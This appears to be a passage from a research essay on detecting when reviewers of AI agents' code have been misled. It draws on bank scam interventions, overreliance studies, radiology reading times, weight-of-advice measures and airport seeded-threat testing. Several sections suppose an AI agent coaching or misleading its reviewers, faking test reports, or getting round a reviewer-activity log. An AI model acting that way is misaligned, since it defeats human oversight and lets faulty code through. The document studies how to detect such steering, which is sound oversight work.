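AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, gives a more detailed account of a successful conversation. A woman in her sixties came into a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, visibly shaken, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She refused a cashier's check or a wire transfer. The manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and asked about the boat, but the woman could give no details. After about 20 minutes, she said that callers claiming to be a sheriff, a police captain and a judge had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty. They had told her to pay a bond by putting the cash into a cryptocurrency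 machine in a shop.

Pitts asked why the police would want money paid that way. She also asked the woman to fetch her phone from her car. The fraudster had been waiting on the line for 40 minutes, and Pitts says this was when it "clicked" that something was wrong. The woman was now "99.9 percent sure" it was a scam, but she still went to a police station, where officers confirmed there was no warrant.

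The cover story had been good enough to explain the withdrawal but not to survive a question about the boat. It also helped that she had left her phone in the car, since the fraudster couldn't supply an answer. And the last doubt went only when she asked the people who would know whether a warrant existed. (This is a success story that AARP published to promote its own training, so it can't show how often such conversations work.)

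### When a relative raises the alarm

Relatives can know things that questioning the customer would not uncover. In several of the FCA's cases, family members reported both the fraud and the customer's vulnerability, but firms were reluctant to act because the relatives had no authority over the account. One victim's father reported the fraud to a local branch, which did nothing. The payments continued for almost 18 months, and the victim lost £121,000 in total.

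A bank can also give a relative the false impression that it has acted. In a case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, a woman phoned HSBC about her father's payments. A few days later, in March 2025, the bank's security system stopped a payment of £350, and she assumed that HSBC had blocked the account because of her call. Her call had not triggered the stop, which applied only to that payment. Her father went on paying until late April, when remarks he made in a branch worried staff.

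Banks have reason to be careful with relatives. In an American trial of training for bank staff, family members were the perpetrators in 70% of the cases where employees saved a customer's money. A relative who asks a bank to restrict an account could be trying to control it. The FCA says firms may sometimes engage with a relative who has no formal authorisation, if there are signs of fraud or coercion and the firm respects data protection law. A bank could also treat a relative's report as a reason to ask the customer better questions, without telling the relative anything about the account.

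### Training bank staff to ask

That American trial tested BankSafe, an hour-long online course that AARP developed. Employees watch videos based on real cases, play the part of a teller, and practise asking probing questions. AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology followed 1,816 employees for six months and compared those who took the course with a control group. The employees worked at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) gives the main results.

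| Outcome | Trained staff | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total money saved for customers | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money saved per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Improvement in knowledge test scores | 133% | 33% |

The trained staff also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents. Based on the totals and averages, there were about 1,040 trained employees and 780 in the control group, so the difference in savings per employee is the fairer comparison.

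A single case may account for much of that difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports, among the results, that one customer avoided losing $500,000. If the total includes that $500,000, one case makes up more than half of the money saved. Without it, trained employees would have saved about $385 each, which is still more than five times the control group's $70 but far less than the twelvefold difference in the headlines.

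The trial also provides little evidence about victims coached by distant fraudsters. According to AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds*, most of the course deals with perpetrators who know the victim. A teller may see a nephew answering for his aunt at the counter, but not someone who coached her by phone the night before.

More importantly for anyone designing a detector, these figures don't include a false alarm rate. Employees who suspected everyone would report more incidents and save more money, but they would also question many customers who were telling the truth.

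Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) ran a smaller randomised trial, described in *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*. They asked 154 trainee health and social care practitioners to judge case descriptions online, taught 78 of them how experts use the information in such cases, and then had everyone judge more cases. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* reports that the training improved the trainees' decisions. The researchers assessed this partly by how closely the trainees' ratings followed experts' ratings of the same cases, and a trainee who suspected everybody would not score well on that measure. The trainees were reading descriptions, however, whereas a banker who talks to the customer can ask for more information before deciding.

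### When the bank calls the police

Under the UK's Banking Protocol, which dates from 2016, branch staff who are worried about an unusual transaction ask the customer what the money is for. They may also ask whether someone claiming to be from the police or the bank's fraud department has been in touch. If the answers worry them, they can make an emergency call, and police officers come to the branch.

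UK Finance counted 12,034 such calls in 2025. It credits them with preventing £58.8 million of losses, or almost £4,900 a call, and with 136 arrests. The totals since the scheme began are more than 81,000 calls, £433 million of prevented losses and 1,662 arrests. In one case from April 2025, two customers who had already paid £16,000 for work on their gutters returned to the branch after the roofers demanded another £15,000. The roofers had followed them there in a van, which police stopped, arresting both occupants.

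That case was easy in one respect, because the suspects were outside. Only about one call in 90 leads to an arrest, and an online fraudster may be in another country. Without an arrest, the visit has to work by changing the customer's mind.

The Banking Protocol sometimes fails to stop a scam victim from paying. The Financial Ombudsman Service dealt with a case in which a Halifax customer gave the bank inaccurate reasons for his payments. The bank questioned him by phone, called him into a branch and invoked the Protocol, but he still wanted to pay after the police had intervened. He sent the scammers about £174,000 in total, some of it borrowed. Firms in the FCA's review also said that the Protocol isn't always effective when a customer remains under the fraudster's influence.

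The scheme's figures don't show how common this is. UK Finance counts the money customers kept at the time, but it has no comparison group to show what they would have done if the police had not come. Customers might also have paid later by another route, a problem that affects payment holds too.

The scheme has been slow to expand beyond branches. Credit Connect's *Banking Protocol scheme stops £202m of fraud* describes an enhanced version for phone and online banking, which 42 of the UK's 45 police forces had joined. Staff who suspect a scam first ask the customer to visit a branch, and if the customer can't, police may go to their home. But Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* found that this expansion appeared to have stalled. The amount of fraud the scheme prevents each year has changed little. It was £60.7 million in 2021, £54.7 million in 2023 and £58.8 million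 in 2025.

### Questioning an overseer

A manager who asks a reviewer why they approved an AI agent's code change will probably get a good answer, because the agent attached an explanation to the change. A reviewer who merely found that explanation convincing can repeat it as fluently as one who checked every line.

A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer reached their own conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has misled 10% of reviewers, and that 90% of the misled reviewers and 95% of the others can explain why the change is safe. A good explanation then lowers the chance that a reviewer was misled only from 10% to about 9.5%.

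The manager could learn more by asking about something the reviewer should have seen or done, such as which input they tried on the login page and what happened, and then comparing the answer with the test log. If 80% of the reviewers who were not misled could answer correctly but only 20% of the misled ones could, a correct answer would lower the chance that the reviewer had been misled to under 3%. A wrong answer would raise it to about 31%, so most reviewers who answered wrongly would not have been misled. They might have forgotten, or skipped the test because they were tired. A wrong answer would still be a good reason to look at the change again.

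The bank cases suggest how to choose these questions. The evidence should come from somewhere the AI can't write to, since an agent that can mislead a reviewer could also fake a test report, much as one victim produced fabricated documents. The evidence should also bear on the actual danger. If the tests don't cover the part of the code that could do harm, showing that a change passes them is a bit like showing that the gold dealer is genuine.

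Talking to the reviewer without the AI available probably also helps. A reviewer with access to the AI can paste a manager's question into a chat window and get a polished reply in seconds, whereas the woman in Ohio couldn't consult the fraudster about the boat. A fixed list of questions may also lose its value if the AI can read it and answer every item in its first note.

Reviewers who hide nothing may be more common, and the Iraq payment is a better comparison for them. A persuaded reviewer might openly say they skipped the usual security check because the agent had explained why it didn't apply. The manager has to know enough to find that alarming. A colleague who reports that someone on the team has started approving whatever the agent proposes is also worth listening to, though colleagues can have motives of their own.

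None of this has been tested on the overseers of AI systems. Researchers don't know whether a colleague's questions can identify which reviewers an AI has misled, or whether the questions that worked on some bank customers would change the mind of a professional who has accepted a bad technical argument. They also don't know how often an AI system would coach an overseer without being told to. A fairly simple experiment could test the first point. Researchers could give some reviewers an honest AI and others a misleading one, have a colleague question all of them without knowing who had which, and count the hits and false alarms.

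## Signals in how a person works: clicks, pauses, copying and calls

Unlike answers to questions, records of a reviewer's clicks, pauses and pasting don't depend on what the reviewer remembers and is willing to say. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched such records for signs that people were accepting a chatbot's mistakes.

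### Planting errors and logging clicks

The participants were 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, who were given a chatbot built on GPT-4. They ranked 15 items by usefulness to someone stranded on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each attempt.

The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers. It put the survival items in the wrong order, altered 11 facts from the article, and gave 20 false details about Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, participants did one scenario with the chatbot and one without, and the score reflected how much worse they did with it.

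A browser extension logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy, paste and deletion, plus any pause longer than three seconds. Each task yielded 60 to 70 usable logs. The researchers cut each log into overlapping clips of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network turned each clip into a list of 64 numbers, so that similar sequences of actions got similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped similar clips. The researchers gave each clip its participant's score for the whole task, so a group with a high average score contained behavior that people who kept many errors tended to show.

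The program found 154 groups of clips. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose scores replicated in data set aside for testing, and 18 of those had scores clearly above or below the rest. They read the most typical clips in these groups and described five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | People who kept more errors | People who kept fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Copied and pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so 1–3 times, sometimes editing the text afterwards |
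| Reading the task | Summary, trip | Did not show this pattern | Scrolled through the task page, typically within the first half-minute |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to it for each item, switching pages 3–4 times in 10 seconds | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely, typed and deleted |
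| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a question to the chatbot | Did not show this pattern |

The hesitation pattern matters most for steering. The nine people who showed it noticed that something might be wrong but then accepted the chatbot's answer. Questions in this group included "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant described discussing the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Like the scam victims who took their doubts to the fraudster, these people asked the source they doubted. A detector that treated sceptical questions as a sign of careful review would not have flagged them.

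### How much the patterns can support

Liu and colleagues give no hit rate, false alarm rate or other conventional measure of how strongly a pattern predicts overreliance. To show reliability, they required a group's average score in the test data to be within 0.15 of its average in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found no significant difference between the two in a statistical test. Small samples pass that test easily because they rarely show significant differences. The clips start only one second apart, so thousands of them provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Some patterns are based on fewer than ten people, and the researchers say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

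The study is also correlational. A student who was bored or short of time would probably paste more and check less, without trusting the chatbot more than others did.

A bigger problem for building a detector is that no participant worked with an accurate chatbot. Pasting a paragraph from an accurate chatbot produces the same clicks and can be a sensible way to save time. The experiment therefore can't show how often an alarm based on copying would flag someone who had done nothing wrong.

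The score also cannot separate manipulation from carelessness. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors if challenged, although persuasion was not its goal. For example, it might say that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. The chatbot may therefore have argued some of the people who hesitated out of a correct belief, while others never looked for errors. The score measures overreliance and treats both groups alike. To find a signature of manipulation, researchers would need to compare this chatbot with one that made the same errors but didn't defend them.

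Records of whether people check an AI's work may be more useful than records of their typing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking whether people click on an AI's sources, since someone who relies heavily on the answers but rarely verifies them may be overreliant even when the results look fine. For a code reviewer, the equivalent of clicking on a source would be opening the files that the agent's note describes.

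### What banks and phone networks measure

Banks look for customers who are slower than usual. A speaker at a conference covered by the financial news site Finextra said that people normally get through their banking app with a few confident clicks, but slow down when someone on the phone is telling them what to do. Finextra's *Five behaviours that indicate a social engineering scam* reports that about 10% of banking sessions involving an impersonation scam last more than half an hour, compared with 1% of genuine sessions, though these figures appear to come from a software vendor. An alarm set at half an hour would therefore miss about 90% of these scams.

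Most of the overreliant participants in Liu and colleagues' study took shortcuts, which is partly the opposite of the slowness seen in fraud victims. A fraudster gives the victim extra work by dictating and explaining steps, while a chatbot saves the user work by supplying text to paste. It would therefore be a mistake to use a bank's threshold for hesitation in a code review tool.

A phone call during a payment is a stronger signal. According to PaymentsJournal's *AI Can Detect an Increasingly Large Number of Behaviors and Motivations*, which also seems to use vendor data, the victim was on a call in more than a quarter of confirmed fraud cases. That was 30 times the rate among genuine customers, which implies that about 1% of them were on the phone.

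Banks can use phone network data to detect such calls. *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud* (2024), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, announced Scam Signal, a service developed with UK Finance. It lets a bank check live network data for suspicious call patterns while a customer is paying. By December 2025 it was running on three of the four major UK networks, which cover 85% of mobile users, according to GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025).

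The published results are encouraging, but they come mostly from companies with a stake in the service.

| Source of the figure | Role | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Vodafone | Network operator | 30% more scams detected in a pilot |
| FICO | Supplies fraud software to banks | Detection up to 40% better; false positive rate of 3:1 |
| JT | Supplies the network data to FICO's platform | 41% fewer people scammed, 44% lower losses, 55% fewer false positives |

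The Vodafone figure comes from Vixio's *UK Banks And Mobile Providers Collaborate On New APP Fraud Prevention Tool*, and JT's figure comes from its *Global Telcos Urged to Support New “Scam Signal”*. FICO's ratio presumably means three false alarms for every real fraud. GSMA's case study gives no baseline for the 40% improvement. ITWeb's *GSMA brings real-time scam detection to SA banks* (2026) says "up to 41%", so that figure may be the best result rather than a typical one.

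The Australian bank CommBank has published its own account of a similar system, which it piloted with the phone company Telstra. CommBank (2023) called being on a phone call "the prime indicator" of a scam and estimated from simulations that the tool might prevent losses of up to $15–20 million. CommBank (2024) describes a case in which scammers phoned a customer's landline, persuaded her to install software that gave them control of her computer, and tried to move about $70,000 out of her account. The system raised an alert during the call, the customer confirmed the bank's suspicions, and the bank declined every payment. CommBank says the system has helped save customers millions of dollars, but it gives no hit rate.

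Call data can't help with scams that happen entirely online. According to UK Finance figures quoted by GSMA, scams that start by phone or text make up 16% of APP fraud cases but 36% of losses. Their average loss is therefore about three times that of other cases, so call data is more valuable than the 16% share suggests. The UK government wants networks to share more data. The Home Office (2026) told Parliament in May that workshops on new data-sharing pilots, including some that might use voice data, were still under way.

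### Why a call is harder to hide than an answer

A signal is hard to remove by coaching when it measures something the manipulator needs. A fraudster can prepare a customer for a bank's question with one sentence, but the phone network records the call whether or not the customer mentions it. To remove that signal, the fraudster has to hang up, and then can't dictate the next step, listen to the bank's questions or calm the customer's doubts.

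The South African bank Capitec shows a banner in its app to help customers check whether a caller is really from the bank, but some fraudsters find ways round it. Capitec's *Always verify if it’s us* warns customers not to believe anyone who says the banner is broken, and not to let a caller talk them into using another phone. Revolut's app detects calls made through other apps as well as ordinary ones, according to the payments news site The Paypers. It would still miss a call taken on a second phone, and a romance fraudster who has spent months sending messages may not need to call at all.

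Osaka Prefecture has turned this signal into a rule by banning people aged 65 and over from using cash machines while talking on a mobile phone, though it set no penalty (The Japan Times, 2025). The ban took effect in August 2025. In a question-and-answer document, *「大阪府安全なまちづくり条例」（令和７年改正）Ｑ＆Ａ*, prefectural officials explain that deceived people can hardly prevent the fraud themselves, so banks and other businesses have to step in. Fraud cases in the prefecture rose from 2,644 in 2024 to 3,304 in 2025 (Moriguchi City, 2026). These figures are not a fair test of the ban, because the 2025 total includes frauds that don't involve a cash machine and cases from the seven months before the ban began.

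A phone call during a transfer is suspicious because genuine customers rarely make one, but a reviewer may be in contact with the AI all day, so contact alone is a poor signal. A better candidate is whether the reviewer examined the part of the work that could do harm. An agent trying to get a faulty change approved needs the reviewer to overlook the fault, and a log the agent can't access can show which files the reviewer never opened. The agent could coach the reviewer to scroll through the faulty file so that the log shows it was opened. That would put the fault on the reviewer's screen, but they might still approve the change if the agent had described the faulty lines as harmless beforehand. Keeping such a log also requires monitoring staff closely.

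### When a reviewer's reading time halves

Suppose a reviewer used to spend 12 minutes on each change that an AI agent proposed and now spends six. The agent may be steering the reviewer, but there are also several innocent explanations, and each would come with other signs that an organisation could look for.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The reviewer slows down again after a break, and misses more faults late in a session |
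| Growing skill | The reviewer is also faster on code written by people, and misses no more faults than before |
| Easier changes | A colleague who has never worked with the agent is also faster on its recent changes than on its old ones |
| Justified trust | An independent audit finds that the agent makes fewer mistakes than it used to |
| Steering | The reviewer slows down again when the agent's notes are hidden, and the parts they had been skipping contain faults |

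#### Fast and accurate readers

Medical imaging provides some of the best evidence that faster reading isn't necessarily worse. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women. As the experts worked through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. They found cancers at the same rate throughout, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

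Easier cases can't explain why the experts sped up, because in one arm two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both got faster. Long-term skill is also an unlikely explanation, since the experts partly returned to their old pace after a break. They may have become less willing to call a scan suspicious. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that a Norwegian study found a similar drop in false alarms and a small loss of detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases. A manager who sees a reviewer speed up should check for missed faults as well as false alarms. The experts also chose their own pace and breaks, which a reviewer with a growing queue may be unable to do.

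In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI assistance halved the median reading time per case, from 6 seconds to 3, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the AI and readers found more aneurysms, but inexperienced readers correctly cleared only 66% of healthy patients, compared with 81% without it. That drop could be due to chance, though it is what one would expect if they were accepting the AI's false positives.

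Reading time can also fall for two reasons at once. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had labelled normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The AI probably picked out the easier scans, but its label may also have made radiologists less careful with them. Researchers could separate the two effects by hiding the label on a random selection of scans.

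#### Reviewers who get used to an AI

Code reviewers seem to approve more and comment less as they gain experience with AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest tenth. The agents' changes had not become shorter. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient toward all code.

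However, the median wait between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Much of that was probably time in a queue, so an organisation should measure active reading time rather than the gap between two timestamps. Workload may also explain part of the change in behaviour. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, in a company with a mandate to double output, approvals without any comment rose for each reviewer while reviews with comments stayed fairly flat.

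Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers get used to approving and stop looking closely. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before. That argument is weak, because reviewers with good reason to expect fewer mistakes also have good reason to spend less time looking for them. The study did not measure whether the agents' code had improved.

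In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much checking is worthwhile. In the model, the chance of missing a fault falls exponentially with checking time. In the main example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of changes are faulty, and the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(*q* / 0.85%), where *q* is the share of faulty changes.

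If 10% of the agent's changes are faulty, the formula gives a reading time of about 12 minutes. If the agent improves until only 3% are faulty, it gives about six minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of all changes would be released with a fault, so the reviewer who halved their reading time may have been exactly right. But if the reviewer wrongly believes the agent has improved, and 10% of its changes are still faulty, reading for six minutes would let about 2.8% of all changes be released with a fault.

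The reviewer behaves identically in the last two cases and would catch the same share of seeded faults, about 72%, down from 92% when they spent 12 minutes. To tell justified trust from misplaced trust, an organisation has to find out how often the agent is wrong, for example by having someone who hasn't seen its notes check a random sample of its changes. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust only on AI reviewers. When these reviewers were told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

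#### Testing for steering

Misplaced trust can come from habit as well as from persuasion. An organisation could test the agent's influence on a reviewer by hiding the agent's notes on a random selection of changes. If the reviewer takes 12 minutes without a note and six with one, the notes caused the difference. That is not evidence of manipulation, because an accurate note can also save time.

The organisation would then need to know which files the reviewer skipped. If the notes lead reviewers away from faulty files more often than from sound ones, they are making the review worse, whether the agent is hiding faults or making the same mistakes in its notes as in its code.

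A steered reviewer also might not speed up. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, when software marked suspicious areas on chest X-rays, radiologists found the abnormality sooner, but they looked at it for longer and their total reading time increased. An AI agent could likewise get a reviewer to spend a long time examining a harmless function when the fault is in another file. An alarm based on reading time would miss this, but a record of which files the reviewer opened might reveal it.

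## Signals in the record of decisions

A click log can record that a reviewer never opened a file, but not whether the verdict was wrong. Verdicts are more direct evidence of steering, because steering does most of its harm by changing them. But a single approval reveals very little unless it can be compared with something, most simply the reviewer's opinion before the AI spoke.

### Judgements before and after advice

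Psychologists who study advice ask people for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person then moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% risk that a code change will cause a failure. The AI estimates 10%, and the reviewer settles on 14%. The reviewer has moved 16 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.8. A reviewer who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it completely would score 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a simpler measure called the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's.

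The formula is unreliable when the two estimates start close together. If they are equal, it divides by zero, and if they are two points apart, a one-point change counts as a weight of 0.5. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases, and their choices can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with advice from what the study calls an enterprise AI or a personal AI. One method left out gaps of under five units, limited every weight to between 0 and 1, and averaged the results by person. It gave 0.38 for the enterprise AI and 0.41 for the personal one. Another method, which gave larger gaps more weight, produced 0.65 and 0.55. The two methods rank the AIs' influence in opposite order, although the margins of error are too wide to settle which had more. An organisation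 should choose its method before it looks at the data.

A reviewer ought to move toward good advice, so a high weight isn't a sign of steering. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The weight a reviewer gives to right advice should therefore be compared with the weight they give to wrong advice. A reviewer whose weights are 0.8 for right advice and 0.2 for wrong advice is using the AI well, while one whose weights are 0.8 and 0.7 is following it almost regardless of what it recommends.

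An AI's influence can also grow while people's ability to tell good advice from bad stays the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an interface presented advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice with one version, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. The second version made people follow more advice of both kinds without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart. The share of trials in which they either followed good advice or rejected bad advice still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was usually right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement, and it would be a real one as long as the AI's mistakes did no more harm than its correct advice did good. The same change would be dangerous if the AI were misleading people about a few important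 matters.

Measuring the weight of advice requires the reviewer to record an opinion before any contact with the AI, including reading its note on the change. Busy reviewers may enter a careless first estimate to get past the form. Others may think harder because they have to write something down, which improves the review but changes the behaviour the organisation wanted to measure.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often advice changes people's minds in studies that didn't record a first opinion, by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about a case, but only 10% of the advised group do, the advice has persuaded 75% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. The researchers calculate this rate separately for correct and incorrect advice. The method works for a group, but it can't identify which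 members changed their minds.

None of these measures distinguishes manipulation from overreliance. A reviewer who trusts the AI completely would give wrong advice a weight of 1 even if the AI offered no argument for it. To isolate the effect of the arguments, an organisation could show some reviewers only the AI's verdict and others the verdict with its reasons. If reviewers give wrong advice more weight when they see the reasons, the reasons are misleading them. Conversations had this effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where bare hints persuaded far fewer participants.

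### Seeded cases

Seeded cases let an organisation know for certain whether a verdict was right. Airports have planted them among real luggage for more than 20 years. Real bombs and guns are very rare in luggage, so software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of them to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags, records whether the screener spots them, and immediately tells the screener the answer. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this is partly to keep screeners alert, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

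For a code reviewer, a seeded case could be a change with a known security hole. The organisation also needs to plant changes it knows are sound, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault. With both kinds, it can use signal detection theory to tell whether a reviewer who starts missing faults can no longer tell good work from bad, or still can but has become less willing to reject anything.

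The theory assumes that each change looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects every change that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but some sound changes look more suspicious than some faulty ones. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between how suspicious faulty and sound changes look on average, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the two averages, and higher when the reviewer needs more evidence to reject a change.

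d′ = z(faults caught) − z(sound work rejected)

*c* = −½ × [z(faults caught) + z(sound work rejected)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The table applies the formulas to an invented reviewer.

| Period | Faults caught | Sound work wrongly rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
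| Later | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

On these figures, the reviewer's ability to spot faults is unchanged, but they have become much less willing to reject code. We would expect this if an AI had gradually persuaded them that their doubts weren't worth delaying a release. But a manager demanding faster releases could have the same effect. So could a better AI agent, because reviewers who rarely see faults tend to stop expecting them. A fall in d′ would suggest that the reviewer was having trouble seeing the faults, perhaps because they were tired, the code was unfamiliar, or the AI had explained it misleadingly.

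#### A hidden assumption

The formula for d′ assumes that faulty work varies as much as sound work in how suspicious it looks. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails for luggage. They asked 31 professional screeners to judge some images as they would at work, and others more strictly, passing a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who barely changed their behaviour. When the other 21 were stricter, they caught 90% of familiar prohibited items, up from 79%, and their false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which would normally suggest they had become less perceptive, but eye tracking gave no sign that they had searched any worse.

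The likely explanation is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, which spreads out the impressions they make. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(faults caught) − *s* × z(sound work rejected)]

The number *s* is the spread of the sound cases divided by the spread of the faulty ones. For X-ray screeners, it is about 0.5 to 0.6. The 21 screeners' discernment hardly changed on this measure (2.03 and 2.08).

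The correction changes the conclusion about the invented code reviewer. If *s* is 0.6, their discernment fell from 1.95 to 1.49. They caught 50% of the faults, whereas a reviewer who had only become more lenient, and now rejected 2% of sound work, would still have caught about 65%. Whether the reviewer has lost discernment therefore depends on *s*, which the organisation may not know. Bugs also vary widely in how hard they are to find, so relying on d′ alone would be unwise. An organisation could estimate *s* by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict, as Sterchi and colleagues did with another 124 screeners, and treating each level of confidence as a different threshold.

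### How many seeded cases are enough

Percentages like these can come from very few cases. If the reviewer caught 16 of 20 seeded faults last quarter and 10 of 20 this quarter, the rate fell from 80% to 50%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, meaning that if nothing about the reviewer had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With 40 cases in each quarter and the same percentages, the *p*-value would be about 0.01. Wrong rejections are even harder to measure because they are rare. If the reviewer wrongly rejected 5 of 50 sound changes last quarter and 1 of 50 this quarter, the *p*-value would be about 0.20.

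Airports have far more data. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They calculated how many images each screener would have to see in six months for the scores to be reliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck.

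| Reliability | Suitable use | Planted images needed per screener |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93–189 |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining | 159–324 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for such decisions | 357–728 |

The lower figures come from the first half-year and the higher ones from the last. Screeners caught more of the planted images over time, until most scored near the maximum and the test was of little use for comparing them. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

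Their data fit a standard formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test. By this formula, if 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 cases give only about 0.3. If code reviewers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, most of the difference between two reviewers' scores on 20 seeded changes would therefore be luck. Small samples also make it hard for an organisation to tell whether one reviewer has changed. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 80%, their score can easily be off by 18 points in either direction on 20 cases, and by 8 points on 100.

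In the airport study, about 3% of bags contained a planted image. At that rate, a code reviewer who checks 20 changes a day would need about eight months to see 100 planted faults. Planting more would speed this up, but it would take more of reviewers' time and teach them to expect faults more often than they occur in real work. It may be more practical to pool a team's results, and to treat an individual's score as a reason to look at their recent approvals rather than as a finding about them.

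#### Do planted cases predict real performance?

Airports can check screeners' results on planted images against covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues compared the two in 1,184 tests and found that screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% better odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught a smaller share of real items (79% on average) than of planted images, so planted-image scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real items.

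One reason is that planted images can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged about a third to be unrealistic. Sometimes the added item seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of images with an item added to loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with an item added inside a bag. Planted bugs could also look fake, for example if their style doesn't match the surrounding code, and reviewers might learn to recognize these signs instead of the bugs themselves.

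The airport system also gives no proper false alarm rate, because screeners often stop bags for good reasons unrelated to planted images, such as an oversized bottle of liquid. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a better arrangement for checked luggage. Those screeners worked out of passengers' sight, so the software could show them complete images of bags, half of them harmless. Their scores were also far more consistent than scores from hand luggage, probably in part because the images were harder and hadn't been placed in a random bag at a random angle.

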